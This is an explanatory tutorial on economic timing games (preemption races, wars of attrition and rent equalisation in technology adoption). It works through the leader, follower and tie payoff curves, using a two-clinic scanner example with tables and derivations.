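# Preemption, wars of attrition and rent equalisation: how to predict who moves first, and when

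## What a timing game is and what is needed to solve one

In a timing game, each player's only decision is when to make one irreversible move, and each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists use timing games to study when firms adopt a technology, enter a market or leave one. Biologists use them to study how long two animals will keep up a contest over food or territory.

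Two rival printing firms are each deciding when to buy a new press that would cut their costs. The price of the press is falling, so a firm that waits pays less, but it risks losing some customers if its rival installs the press first. Such delays can be long. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, was available from 1949, but the first big American producer adopted it only in 1964, according to Hoppe's 2002 survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*.

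Suppose two ferry companies serve an island that has only enough traffic for one. While both operate, each loses a million a month. Once one closes, the other has a business worth ten million. Each would like the other to leave, but loses more money the longer it waits.

In both cases, two players each have one irreversible move (buying the press or closing the route). The cases differ in whether waiting helps or hurts the players, and in whether it is better to move first or second. Waiting helps the printing firms because the press gets cheaper, but each fears that the other will buy first. The danger is preemption, which means moving earlier than one would like so that the rival does not move first. The ferry companies are in a war of attrition, since waiting hurts them both and each wants the other to close first. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*,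 sort the economic literature into these two classes and then study games that belong to neither. In their motivating example, a radio station gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller, so a listener wants to ring neither too early nor too late.

### Leader, follower and the three payoffs

The leader is the player who moves first, and the follower is the player who moves later, at the time that is best for it. The dates the players choose determine these roles, which are not fixed beforehand. The terms can mislead in the ferry case, because the leader is the company that gives up the route and the follower is the one that keeps it.

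Solving a timing game requires three payoffs for every date t at which the first move might come. L(t) is what the leader earns, F(t) is what the follower earns, and M(t) is what each earns if both move together. Each payoff covers the whole game, including profits or losses before t. For the ferry companies, suppose the first closure comes after six months, and ignore interest. The leader has lost six million and gets nothing more, so L is minus six million. The follower has lost the same amount but now owns a business worth ten million, so F is plus four million. If both close that day, each has lost six million and neither has the route, so M is minus six million.

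For the printing firms, L(t) consists of ordinary profits until t, less the price of the press at t, plus high profits while only the leader has the press, plus more modest profits after the follower has bought one too. F(t) consists of ordinary profits until t, low profits while only the rival has the press, and then the profits from the follower's own purchase, less the lower price it pays. Once the leader has bought, the follower has no rival left to preempt, so it picks the date that suits it best. L(t) and F(t) already include this best reply, so the firms compete only over the date of the first purchase.

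Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, assumes that one firm's investment never helps the other, so M(t) is never greater than F(t) or L(t). A follower can always copy the leader at once and get M(t), so choosing its own date gives it at least that much. A leader whose rival invests later is for a while the only firm that has invested, which is worth at least as much to it as investing at the same time.

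A first move deters a rival because it is irreversible. If a printing firm could return its press for a refund, buying one would deter nobody. Since it cannot, the rival expects a competitor with permanently lower costs, finds its own purchase less profitable and delays it. Steg credits this argument to Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), the benchmark paper on races between two firms.

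There is a first-mover advantage at date t when L(t) exceeds F(t), and a second-mover advantage when F(t) exceeds L(t). The ferry companies face a second-mover advantage at every date, equal to the ten million that the route is worth to a sole operator.

### Discounting, equilibrium and chance

Discounting converts a future payoff into its value today. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a profit of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 now. L, F and M are all discounted to date 0, the start of the game. Discounting doesn't affect whether leading beats following at a given date, since both payoffs shrink by the same factor, but it can change which date is better for a player. At the same interest rate, a firm that could gain 80 by moving today or 100 by moving in ten years should move today, although a chart of undiscounted values would show a higher payoff from waiting. Steg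 warns that plots for models with random demand often use current, undiscounted values, which show where the first-mover advantage lies but can hide how the reward for waiting changes over time.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own plan. If one ferry company plans to close today and the other plans to stay whatever happens, neither can gain by changing its plan, because the first would only lose money by staying against a rival that won't leave, and the second already gets the route to itself without taking losses.

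Some equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Subgame perfection rules these out by requiring that every player's plan still be its best choice after any history of play. Suppose a printing firm threatens to buy a press the day after its rival does, even though it would then do better to wait four years for a lower price. A rival that thinks ahead will ignore the threat, and an equilibrium that depends on it is not subgame-perfect.

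To apply this test, a solver has to know what each player would do at every date, including dates the player never expected to reach. A firm that means to buy in year six still needs a plan for year seven, in case year six passes without a purchase. *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (Laraki, Solan and Vieille, 2003) imposes two conditions on these plans. A plan for the game from year seven onward may not include a move before year seven. Plans for different starting dates must also agree, so that a player does not change its chosen date before reaching it.

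A pure strategy names one date for the move, while a mixed strategy spreads the move over many dates according to fixed probabilities. For example, a ferry company might roll a ten-sided die on the first of each month and close if it shows a one. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a player moves now, given that nobody has moved yet. For the ferry company it is one tenth every month. The chance, seen from the start, that the company closes in exactly the sixth month is lower, about 6 per cent, because none of the first five rolls can show a one. In continuous time, if G(t) is the probability that a player's own random date falls at or before t, and G changes smoothly, the hazard rate is G′(t) / (1 − G(t)).

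M(t), the payoff from a tie, also matters little when two players draw their dates independently from smooth distributions, because they will almost never pick the same instant. It can decide the outcome when both want to move at the same moment, as in a race, and Laraki and colleagues note that the analysis of preemption is sensitive to it.

### Whether the players see each other move

Timing games take the terms "noisy" and "silent" from duels. Two duellists walk towards each other, each with one bullet, and each becomes more accurate as the distance closes. If the pistols are noisy, a duellist who hears the other fire and miss can wait until a hit is certain. If they are silent, the duellist does not know the other has fired and shoots when planned. The formulas in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics score a kill as plus one and being killed as minus one. Suppose one duellist fires when the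 chance of a hit is 0.6, and the other plans to fire at 0.8. With silent pistols, the first duellist's expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.28. With noisy pistols, a miss is fatal because the opponent can then walk up to point-blank range, so the expected score drops to 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20.

In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) extend the distinction between noisy and silent games to economic games. In a noisy game, a player who plans to wait until t can see what happens before t and respond. In a silent game, each player commits at the outset to a date and moves then, whatever the other has done.

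This changes the result for the printing firms. Suppose one firm plans to buy a press in year six and the other in year ten, and the firm that buys first earns more. In a silent game, the second firm would not gain by buying just before year six, because the first firm's press would still arrive in year six and the second firm would have paid a high price for a few days' lead. These dates can therefore form a precommitment equilibrium, in which each player fixes its date at the start and cannot react to the other. In a noisy game, the first firm would see that it had lost the lead and wait until year ten, as any follower would. The second firm would then be the only firm with a press for four years. Each firm therefore has reason to buy before the other, and the first purchase moves earlier until leading earns no more than following, a result known as rent equalisation.

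Few industries fit either the silent or the noisy game exactly. Hoppe points out that fixing dates in advance amounts to assuming infinitely long information lags, while the noisy game assumes negligible ones. Which game better suits a given market depends on whether a firm can learn of its rival's commitment while it is still free to change its own. Park and Smith argue that silent games suit decisions that firms must make long before the action begins, such as entry into high-technology markets and the release dates of films. Exit is nearly always noisy. A ferry company can see whether its rival's boat still sails, so it would make no sense for it to close on a date fixed long ago if the rival had left the week before.

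### Where the theory came from

Duels were the first timing games that mathematicians studied closely. Kirby's biographical essay on the statistician David Blackwell describes the summers of 1948 to 1950, which Blackwell spent at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close military ties, working on when two approaching duellists should fire. Park and Smith date the systematic study of silent duels to a conference that RAND held in 1949. These duels are zero-sum, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses, so they are a poor model of two firms that can both lose by waiting too long or by investing too early.

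The war of attrition came from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed displays, which are contests without decisive physical contact. The animal that persists longer wins, and both are worse off the longer the contest lasts. The animals do not need to calculate anything, because natural selection favours behaviour that leaves more offspring. Maynard Smith looked for a strategy that no rare mutant could beat once the whole population had adopted it. The strategy he found is to persist for a random length of time, because a mutant can beat any fixed length. Contests between equally matched animals should therefore vary widely in length.

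Economists came to timing games through technology adoption. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modelled two firms choosing when to adopt a cost-reducing innovation whose purchase and adjustment costs fall the longer they wait. Each firm fixes its adoption date at the start. Although the firms are identical, they adopt at different dates, and the earlier adopter earns more. The model offered an explanation of diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through an industry, without assuming that some firms are cleverer or better informed than others.

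Fudenberg and Tirole kept the falling cost of adoption but let the firms observe and respond to each other. With two firms, the threat of preemption then removes the earlier adopter's extra profit. They also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, so adoption need not be staggered. Three years later, Hendricks and colleagues analysed the war of attrition in similar generality, allowing for unequal players and contests with a final date.

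### The order of work

Someone who has to solve a timing game, or judge a solution, can work through it in five steps.

1. Draw the curves. Find the follower's best reply to a first move at each date, then compute L(t), F(t) and M(t), all discounted to date 0.

2. Read the incentive. Mark the dates at which L lies above F and those at which it lies below, and note whether L is rising or falling. A second-mover advantage does not by itself make a war of attrition. While the press is still very expensive, a printing firm would rather follow than lead, yet neither firm minds waiting, because L rises as the price drops. The story behind the game can also mislead. Laraki and colleagues observe that two firms in a declining market need not be in a war of attrition if the profits of a sole survivor go up and down with the business cycle.

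3. Solve the contest that the curves reveal. In a race, the candidate for the first move is the preemption date T1, the first date at which L rises to meet F. In a waiting contest, look both for equilibria in which one player gives in at once and for hazard rates that leave each player indifferent between moving now and moving a moment later.

4. Check the assumptions. The benchmark has two identical firms, certain returns and moves that the rival sees immediately. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that equal rents do not carry over to oligopolies in general. Hoppe describes a model in which the first adopter reveals whether a technology works, and there a small fall in the probability of success can turn a race into a waiting game.

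5. Compare the answer with evidence. If the race is the right model, the first adoption should come earlier than a leader safe from preemption would choose, and the leader should end up no richer than the follower once the higher price it paid is counted. If the war of attrition is the right model and the players randomise, similar pairs of rivals should hold out for very different lengths of time.

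## Drawing the payoff curves and reading the incentive from them

Reinganum and Fudenberg and Tirole made different assumptions about whether firms can respond to each other, but they started from the same model of an industry. Two identical firms can each buy a new technology once, at any date. A firm's yearly profit depends on whether it has bought the technology and on how many firms have done so. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, writes this profit as π₀(m) for a firm that has not adopted and π₁(m) for a firm that has, where m is the number of adopters so far. With two firms there are four figures:

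- π₀(0), for each firm when neither has adopted
- π₁(1), for a firm that is the only adopter
- π₀(1), for a firm whose rival is the only adopter
- π₁(2), for each firm once both have adopted

An adopter also pays a one-off cost to buy the technology and get it running. The usual conditions, which Hoppe lists, are that this cost falls quickly at first and more slowly later, that it starts high enough that no one adopts at once, and that it eventually approaches zero, so that someone will eventually adopt any technology that raises profits at all. In the formulas below, c(t) is the cost of adopting at date t, discounted to date 0 like the payoffs.

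### The assumption about who gains more

The model also assumes that the first adopter gains more from adopting than the second does:

π₁(1) − π₀(0) > π₁(2) − π₀(1)

A solver can check this against a model of the market. Voudon (2019), in *Technology Adoption under Asymmetric Market Structure*, derives the profits for two firms that sell the same good and each choose how much to produce, taking the other's output as given. Let S be the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' present cost per unit, and let d be the amount by which the technology cuts that cost. Each firm earns S²/9 a year before anyone adopts. A sole adopter earns (S + 2d)²/9 and its rival earns (S − d)²/9. Once both have adopted, each earns (S + d)²/9. The first adopter therefore gains 4d(S + d)/9 a year and the second gains 4dS/9, which is always less.

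If S is 12 and d is 3, for example, each firm starts with a profit of 16 a year. After one firm adopts, it earns 36 and its rival earns 9. After both have adopted, each earns 25. The first adopter gains 20 a year and the second gains 16, because a saving of 3 on every unit is worth more to a firm that sells more units. The first adopter's output goes from 4 to 6, and the second's from 3 to 5.

Identical firms have reason to adopt at different dates only if each adopter gains less than the one before, a result Hoppe credits to Quirmbach. Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, found that when the gain shrinks this way, adoption stays staggered even as the number of firms goes to infinity.

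### Finding the follower's date

In Example A, two clinics are each considering buying a scanner to offer a new kind of scan. A clinic earns nothing from these scans until it has a scanner, 10 a year while it is the only clinic with one, and 4 a year once both have one. (All amounts are in thousands of dollars.) The scanner costs 200 today, and its price falls continuously at 10 per cent a year. The discount rate is also 10 per cent a year.

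The solution begins with the follower, because the leader cannot value its own move without knowing how long it will be alone. Once one clinic has bought, the other simply has to decide when a scanner that brings in 4 a year is worth its price. By putting off the purchase for a year, it gives up 4 in profit. It also saves about 20 per cent of the price, since the price drops by 10 per cent and the clinic keeps the use of its money for another year, which is worth another 10 per cent. The follower should therefore buy when 20 per cent of the price equals 4, which is when the price reaches 20. That happens after 23.0 years. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, gives the general condition for a cost that falls at a constant rate a when the discount rate is r:

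π₁(2) − π₀(1) = (a + r) × (price at date T2)

Here T2 is the follower's best date. In Example A, the follower pays 20 in year 23.0 for an income of 4 a year forever, which is worth 40 at that date. The net gain of 20 is worth 2 when discounted to date 0.

The follower's best date is the same whether the leader bought in year 5 or year 15, because the follower's profit depends on whether the leader has a scanner, not on how long it has had one. If the leader waits until after T2, the follower buys immediately after the leader does, because the price is already low enough.

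### Writing out L, F and M

Let x = exp(−rt), which is the value today of one dollar received at date t, and let x₂ be the same thing for date T2. A profit of 1 a year from date t onwards, for ever, is worth x/r today. For any first move before T2, the three payoffs are then:

L(t) = [π₀(0)(1 − x) + π₁(1)(x − x₂) + π₁(2)x₂] / r − c(t)

F(t) = [π₀(0)(1 − x) + π₀(1)(x − x₂) + π₁(2)x₂] / r − c(T2)

M(t) = [π₀(0)(1 − x) + π₁(2)x] / r − c(t)

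In L and F, the bracketed terms cover the periods before either firm adopts, while only the leader has adopted, and after both have. L and F differ in the middle term and in when the firm pays for the technology. M has no middle term because neither firm is ever the only adopter.

In Example A, x = exp(−0.1t) and x₂ = 0.1. The scanner's price at date t is 200x, which is worth 200x² when discounted to date 0. Before year 23.0 the payoffs are:

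L(t) = 100(x − 0.1) + 40 × 0.1 − 200x² = 100x − 6 − 200x²

F(t) = 40 × 0.1 − 200 × 0.1² = 2

M(t) = 40x − 200x²

From year 23.0 onwards, L and F both equal M because the follower buys as soon as the leader does. The table gives values for selected years.

| Year of first purchase | Price of scanner | L | F | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200.0 | −106.0 | 2.0 | −160.0 |
| 5 | 121.3 | −18.9 | 2.0 | −49.3 |
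| 8 | 89.9 | −1.4 | 2.0 | −22.4 |
| 10 | 73.6 | 3.7 | 2.0 | −12.4 |
| 12 | 60.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −6.1 |
| 13.9 | 50.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |
| 18 | 33.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 23.0 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

L starts far below F, crosses it a little after year 9 (the preemption date), peaks at 6.5 in year 13.9, and falls to meet F in year 23.0. M rises from below and meets them there.

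L peaks when the price is 50, because a year's delay then saves 20 per cent of 50, or 10, which equals the profit the leader gives up by waiting. After that the price keeps falling, but each year's delay shortens the leader's time alone before the follower arrives in year 23.0, and the lost profit exceeds the saving.

F is flat in Example A because a clinic without a scanner earns nothing from scans, whether or not its rival has one. In most markets the leader takes customers from the follower, so π₀(1) is less than π₀(0). In that case F rises until T2 because, as Hendricks explains, a later first move shortens the time the follower spends at a disadvantage. F would be higher throughout if copying the leader cost less than going first.

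M is the lowest curve before T2. In year 10, for instance, two clinics buying together would each pay 73.6 for an income of only 4 a year.

### Checking where L starts

Sketching the model's usual picture without computing the curves can get the left-hand end wrong. Hendricks assumes that, at date 0, a short delay saves more than the extra profit a sole adopter would make in that time, and takes this to mean that F starts above L. In Example A the saving is 40 a year against an extra profit of 10, and F does start above L.

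But the condition only guarantees that L starts out rising. Suppose the scanner costs 60 today instead of 200. Delay initially saves 12 a year, still more than 10, so L rises at first. The follower now buys when the price reaches 20, in year 11.0, and earns 6.7. A clinic that buys at date 0 pays 60 for a scanner that brings in 10 a year for eleven years and 4 a year after that, which leaves it with 20. L therefore starts well above F and never rises to meet it. Min-Hung Tsay showed in a 2012 comment on Fudenberg and Tirole that their stated assumptions do not guarantee that a preemption equilibrium exists, so it is worth calculating L(0) and F(0) before looking for a crossing.

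### When a firm is indifferent between moving and waiting

The curves show the payoff to each role at each date. To decide whether to move now, a firm also has to consider what its rival might do if the firm waits.

Suppose that neither firm has moved by date t, and that the rival moves at hazard rate h. If the firm moves now, it gets L(t). If it waits for a very short time dt and then moves, there is a probability h × dt that the rival will have moved first, in which case the firm gets F(t). Otherwise it gets the leader's payoff a moment later, which is L(t) + L′(t)dt, where L′(t) is the slope of L. The firm is indifferent when the two choices are worth the same:

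L(t) = h dt × F(t) + (1 − h dt) × (L(t) + L′(t)dt)

After cancelling L(t) and ignoring terms in dt², which are negligible, this becomes:

L′(t) = h × (L(t) − F(t)), or h = L′(t) / (L(t) − F(t))

In the first version, the left side is the firm's gain from leading slightly later, and the right side is the chance of losing the lead multiplied by the lead's value. M does not appear because firms that randomise smoothly almost never tie.

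In this formula, h is the rival's hazard rate, but the payoffs are the firm's own. So when the players differ, each must move at the rate that keeps the other indifferent.

In year 12 of Example A, L is rising by 0.62 a year and exceeds F by 3.98, so a clinic is indifferent between buying and waiting if its rival buys at a rate of about 0.16 a year. The clinic should buy immediately if the rival's rate is higher and wait if it is lower. In year 10, L is rising faster and exceeds F by less, so the indifference rate is about 1.0 a year. This rate grows without limit as the gap between L and F shrinks to zero at the crossing point, which makes it hard to write down strategies for the start of a race.

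### The four cases

A hazard rate cannot be negative, so the formula can hold only if L′ and L − F have the same sign, meaning that L is either rising and above F or falling and below F. Otherwise one choice is better whatever the rival does. The signs of L′ and L − F together give four cases.

| | L higher than F | F higher than L |
|---|---|---|
| **L rising** | Race: each player would like to lead, but later | Wait: nobody wants to lead yet, and delay costs nothing |
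| **L falling** | Move at once: leading is better, and delay makes it worse | Attrition: each wants the other to move, and delay is costly |

Neither clinic has any reason to buy before about year 9.2 in Example A. A clinic that bought first in those years would do worse than its rival, and worse than if it had led a little later. If its rival buys while it waits, it does even better. The solver can therefore skip these years.

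Between about year 9.2 and year 13.9, the leader's payoff L is still rising, so a clinic that was sure of buying first would wait. In a race, fear of preemption makes the first purchase happen earlier, and the clinics lose some of the savings they could have had from the falling price.

From year 13.9 to year 23.0, a clinic would want to buy at once even if it knew that its rival would not. Waiting lowers the payoff from leading and risks losing the lead. If neither clinic had bought by year 13.9, both would want to buy immediately, and the problem would be that they might buy at the same time.

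**Attrition.** The two ferry companies are in this case, which never arises in Example A. L falls by one million a month, and F is ten million higher than L, so the formula gives a hazard rate of one tenth a month. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* defines the contest by three conditions: F is above L, F is above the payoff from a tie, and L is strictly falling. F does not have to fall, so the prize for outlasting a rival could grow over time, provided that giving up later is still worse than giving up sooner.

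One game can pass through several of these cases. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2018) gives an example in which two firms decide when to leave a market. The first to leave keeps what it has earned so far, so the slope of L is the current profit of a firm that shares the market. The firm that stays gets the same amount plus the value of having the market to itself, so F is never below L. If the ferry route made money for both companies this year and lost money from next year on, the game would start as a case of waiting and become a war of attrition when the losses began.

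Steg also finds that when following is better, players may leave gradually, at a rate that keeps the rival willing to stay, but when leading is better, play typically ends abruptly.

### Common mistakes

**Comparing L and F at a single date.** The gap between L and F has to be read along with the slope of L, and over the whole period rather than at one date. In Example A, L exceeds F by 4.0 in year 12 and by 3.1 in year 18, but a clinic with a secure lead should wait in year 12 and should already have bought by year 18. In year 5, F exceeds L by almost 21, but L is rising, so this is a case of waiting and not a war of attrition.

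This matters even more when the curves have several peaks. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe a market in which later entrants have lower production costs, but the first firm to enter wins loyal customers while it is alone. Both L and F then rise and fall over time, so a pattern seen at one date may reverse a few years later.

Treating the follower's date as fixed understates the payoff from moving first when the rival can see the purchase. Suppose a clinic knows that its rival plans to buy in year 13.9 and considers buying a week earlier. In a silent game, where the rival can't see the purchase, the rival would still buy in year 13.9, and the clinic would get about −2.5, practically the same as in a tie. But a rival that sees the purchase will delay its own until year 23.0, so the clinic is alone for nine years and gets about 6.5.

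The opposite error is to keep the follower's date at T2 when the leader moves after T2. Putting year 30 into the formula 100x − 6 − 200x² gives −1.5 instead of the correct 1.5, because this puts the follower's purchase seven years before the leader's.

The assumption that T2 does not depend on the leader's date also fails in some models. Smirnov and Wait point out that Fudenberg and Tirole can treat the follower's date as given because profits in their model do not depend on how long a firm has been in the market. In the market with loyal customers, profits do depend on this, so the follower's best date changes with the leader's date and has to be recalculated for each point on the curves.

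In some games, the follower cannot change its date. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, study two shops that hold old stock after the wholesale price has gone up. Each shop fixes in advance the date on which it will raise its own price, and until then it earns a profit on the old stock. If its rival raises prices first, it sells even more, but it also runs down its stock faster and may end up with empty shelves and angry customers. A shop might revise its date after seeing the rival's new price if it could, so Stańczak and Struski justify the fixed dates by pointing to promotions that shops schedule in advance and maintenance work for which factories have already booked crews and parts. In such a game, the second mover's payoff depends on its own chosen date as well as the rival's, so the curves L(t) and F(t) from the adoption model are not enough to solve it.

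**Ignoring M.** If both clinics buy in year 12, each gets −6.1. A solver who looks only at L and F will miss this, because buying seems to be worth 6.0 and waiting 2.0. It is not an equilibrium for both clinics to be certain to buy that year, since either would do better by waiting and following.

M can also matter later, when it has a peak of its own. Suppose the two printing firms from the introduction each earn 3 a year with their old presses. A firm earns 7 while only it has the new press, 1 while only its rival does, and 4 once both have one. The price of the press and the discount rate are the same as in Example A. The first adopter gains 4 a year and the second gains 3, so the usual assumption holds. L reaches 29.75 in year 23.0, and the follower's best date is year 25.9. M keeps rising after that and reaches 30.1 in year 36.9, when the press costs only 5.

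The reason is that adopting together gains each firm only 1 a year, so it pays them to keep the old presses until the new one is very cheap. The follower in a race would buy much sooner, to escape a profit of 1 a year. In year 23.0, L is higher than F, which is 29.1. Yet if each firm expects the other to wait until year 36.9, neither gains by leading, since even the best date for leading pays less than waiting. Steg makes the general point that a first-mover advantage today need not cause preemption if the players can expect enough from continuing. In Example A the clinics cannot expect enough, because M never rises above 2 and a clinic that leads in year 13.9 gets 6.5.

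## Solving the race to be first: the preemption date and rent equalisation

### When firms fix their dates in advance

Suppose each clinic in Example A orders a scanner at date 0, with a delivery date it can never change, and neither clinic sees the other's order. Reinganum studied this game. In equilibrium, one clinic takes delivery in year 13.9 and the other in year 23.0. Although the clinics are identical, the early one earns 6.5 and the late one 2.

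We can check this by fixing one clinic's order and trying every other date for its rival. If the late clinic's order is fixed at year 23.0, the early clinic gets L(t) from buying at any earlier date t, and L peaks in year 13.9. Buying after year 23.0 would make it the second clinic to own a scanner and earn it at most 2.

If the early order stands at year 13.9, the late clinic could buy after that date, and then year 23.0 is its best choice. It could also buy before, but it would then earn 10 a year only until its rival's scanner arrived, and 4 a year afterwards. Its payoff would be:

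100(x − 0.25) + 40 × 0.25 − 200x² = 100x − 15 − 200x²

Here 0.25 is the value of x in year 13.9. The payoff is −5.3 in year 10 and rises to −2.5 just before year 13.9, so the late clinic is better off with its payoff of 2.

A clinic that expects its rival to buy before year 17.4 does best to buy in year 23.0, and one that expects its rival to buy later does best to buy in year 13.9. So 13.9 and 23.0 are the only dates that are best replies to each other. The model doesn't determine which clinic buys first. Both would prefer the early date, but if both buy in year 13.9, each gets −2.5.

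Reinganum's diffusion result, that identical firms must adopt at different dates, has a short proof in this setting. Suppose both firms plan to buy on the same day at price p. If the price falls at rate a and the discount rate is r, delay saves (a + r)p a year. Either firm would gain by buying slightly earlier unless this saving is at least π₁(1) − π₀(0), and by buying slightly later unless it is at most π₁(2) − π₀(1). These conditions cannot both hold, because the first adopter gains more than the second. In Example A, the price would have to be at least 50 and at most 20.

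Reinganum attributed the staggering purely to strategic behaviour. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, argued instead that adoption is staggered because benefits and costs both fall for later adoptions, and that strategic behaviour is inessential. The clinic example supports this. The early clinic buys when a year's delay saves 10 and the late one when it saves 4, and neither calculation involves strategy against the other clinic. A company that owned both clinics would stagger its purchases even more, buying one scanner in year 13.9 and never a second, because a second would cut the clinics' combined income from 10 to 8.

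### When each firm can respond to the other

If each clinic can see what the other does and change its plan at any time until it buys, the dates 13.9 and 23.0 no longer form an equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Tirole showed.

1. The clinic that is due to follow expects 2. If it buys just before year 13.9 instead, its rival waits until year 23.0, and the clinic that jumped ahead gets almost 6.5.

2. The clinic that had planned to lead can foresee this, so it plans to buy a little earlier still. Its rival then has the same reason to jump ahead of the new date.

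3. The same reasoning applies at every date at which L exceeds F. Leading pays 6.0 in year 12 and 3.7 in year 10, while following pays 2 throughout.

4. The reasoning stops at the preemption date T1, where L equals F. In year 9.0 leading would pay only 1.6, so nobody wants to jump ahead of a rival that buys at T1.

To find T1 in Example A, set L equal to F:

100x − 6 − 200x² = 2

The solutions are x = 0.4 and x = 0.1. The first gives T1, year 9.2, when the scanner costs 80. The second gives year 23.0, where the curves meet again. One clinic buys at T1, the other buys in year 23.0 for 20, and each earns 2.

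The undercutting takes place only in the clinics' reasoning. An observer would see one purchase in year 9.2 and another almost fourteen years later. The model also does not predict which clinic leads. Hoppe notes that when the firms are identical, each has an even chance of leading.

At T1 a clinic gains nothing by leading instead of following, and L is still rising, so the clinic would rather lead a little later. It buys at T1 only because it expects its rival to buy immediately if it waits. Strategies that make this expectation correct are hard to write down in continuous time, but T1 does not depend on how they are specified.

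### Why no other date is possible

The undercutting argument rules out a first purchase in year 13.9, but it does not prove that every equilibrium starts at T1. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) proves that result for markets in which a firm that has not invested earns the same whether or not its rival has. Example A is such a market, since a clinic without a scanner earns nothing from scans. The proof works backwards from the end and assumes that if both firms try to invest at the same instant, a random draw picks one and the other can then reconsider.

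- **From T2 onwards, both clinics buy at once.** The price is 20 or less, so a year's delay saves less than the 4 a year that a scanner earns, even for a clinic whose rival already has one.

- **Between T1 and T2, somebody buys immediately.** Suppose instead that neither clinic has bought and that their plans put the first purchase at some later date. At least one clinic then expects to follow, or has only an even chance of leading. It could buy just before that date and get almost the whole of L, which is higher than F. If the planned date is T2 itself, where L and F are equal, buying earlier still pays because L falls towards that date.

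- **Before T1, nobody buys.** A clinic that buys then gets less than 2. If it waits, it can get 2 whatever its rival does.

The first purchase must therefore come exactly at T1, and both clinics earn what a follower earns.

The proof needs a T1 to exist, so Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler assume that investing at date 0 costs more than the lone adopter's profit for ever is worth. Example A meets this condition, because the scanner costs 200 and an income of 10 a year is worth 100. It fails at a price of 60, the case in which L starts above F. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that without the condition some firms could invest at once and earn more than the others.

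### Equal payoffs and lost profits

The clinics earn 8.5 between them with fixed dates, but only 4 under the threat of preemption. The follower gets 2 in both cases, so the whole loss falls on the leader. By buying in year 9.2 instead of year 13.9, the leader collects an extra 4.7 years of income at 10 a year, which is worth 15 at date 0. It also pays 80 for the scanner instead of 50, which adds 19.5 to the discounted cost. The difference, 4.5, is the rent dissipation. A company that owned both clinics and bought only one scanner would make 12.5, so rivalry costs the clinics 4 even when they can commit to dates.

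Patients get scans 4.7 years earlier and the manufacturer sells its first scanner for a higher price, so the lost profit is not necessarily waste.

Rent equalisation makes the payoffs equal, but not zero. The leader's payoff falls until it matches the follower's, which is positive in Example A because the follower pays 20 for an income worth 40.

The payoffs would be zero if there were no profit in being second. If two clinics with scanners cut their prices until neither made any money from scans, the second clinic would never buy, and F would be zero. L would then be 100x − 200x², which reaches zero in year 6.9, when the scanner costs 100. The leader would buy then and pay the full value of its monopoly, since an income of 10 a year for ever is worth 100.

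Riordan and Salant (1994) found the same extreme outcome in a model in which technology keeps improving and firms can adopt repeatedly. When firms compete on price (a Bertrand duopoly), one firm makes every adoption and its discounted profits are zero. The result need not hold if they compete on quantity, because a firm with the older technology can still make money.

Rent dissipation also depends on how easily firms can credibly threaten each other. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler describe a 1988 model by Mills in which firms must invest in separate steps, so a credible threat costs money and profits can stay almost as high as a monopolist's. A solver should therefore check whether the investment happens in one step, as buying a scanner may, or in several, as building a factory usually does.

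### How the dates respond to profits and costs

The preemption date depends on the difference between L and F. The profit before anyone adopts, π₀(0), cancels out of that difference because both firms earn it until the first purchase. Firms that now earn a great deal will therefore race as early as firms that earn nothing, provided the other profits are the same.

The remaining terms give a convenient rule when the price falls at the same rate as the discount rate, as in Example A:

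price at T1 + price at T2 = (π₁(1) − π₀(1)) / r

We can derive the rule by writing the price as Kx, where K is today's price. Setting L equal to F gives (π₁(1) − π₀(1))(x − x₂)/r = K(x² − x₂²), and dividing both sides by x − x₂ gives the rule. In Example A the two prices sum to 10/0.1 = 100, and the follower pays 20, so the leader pays 80.

The table changes one figure in Example A at a time. The last row needs a separate calculation because the price no longer falls at the discount rate.

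| | First purchase | Price | Second purchase | Price | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | year 9.2 | 80 | year 23.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Lone adopter earns 12, not 10 | year 6.9 | 100 | year 23.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Each earns 5, not 4, once both adopt | year 9.8 | 75 | year 20.8 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Price falls at 20 per cent a year, not 10 | year 6.1 | 59 | year 13.5 | 13 | 6.9 |

A higher profit for the lone adopter brings the first purchase forward by more than two years but leaves both clinics' payoffs unchanged. If the clinics could commit to dates, the leader would earn 10 instead of 6.5. In the race, the cost of buying earlier uses up the entire improvement. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler prove more generally that a higher profit for any place in the order of investment brings that investment forward, because the more valuable place has to cost more if payoffs are to stay equal.

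A higher profit once both clinics have adopted brings the two purchase dates closer together. The follower buys sooner, which shortens the leader's time alone and makes leading less attractive, so the first purchase comes later. The follower earns more, and so does the leader, because rent equalisation gives them equal payoffs.

A faster fall in price brings both purchases forward and more than triples the payoffs. The leader buys three years earlier and still pays less.

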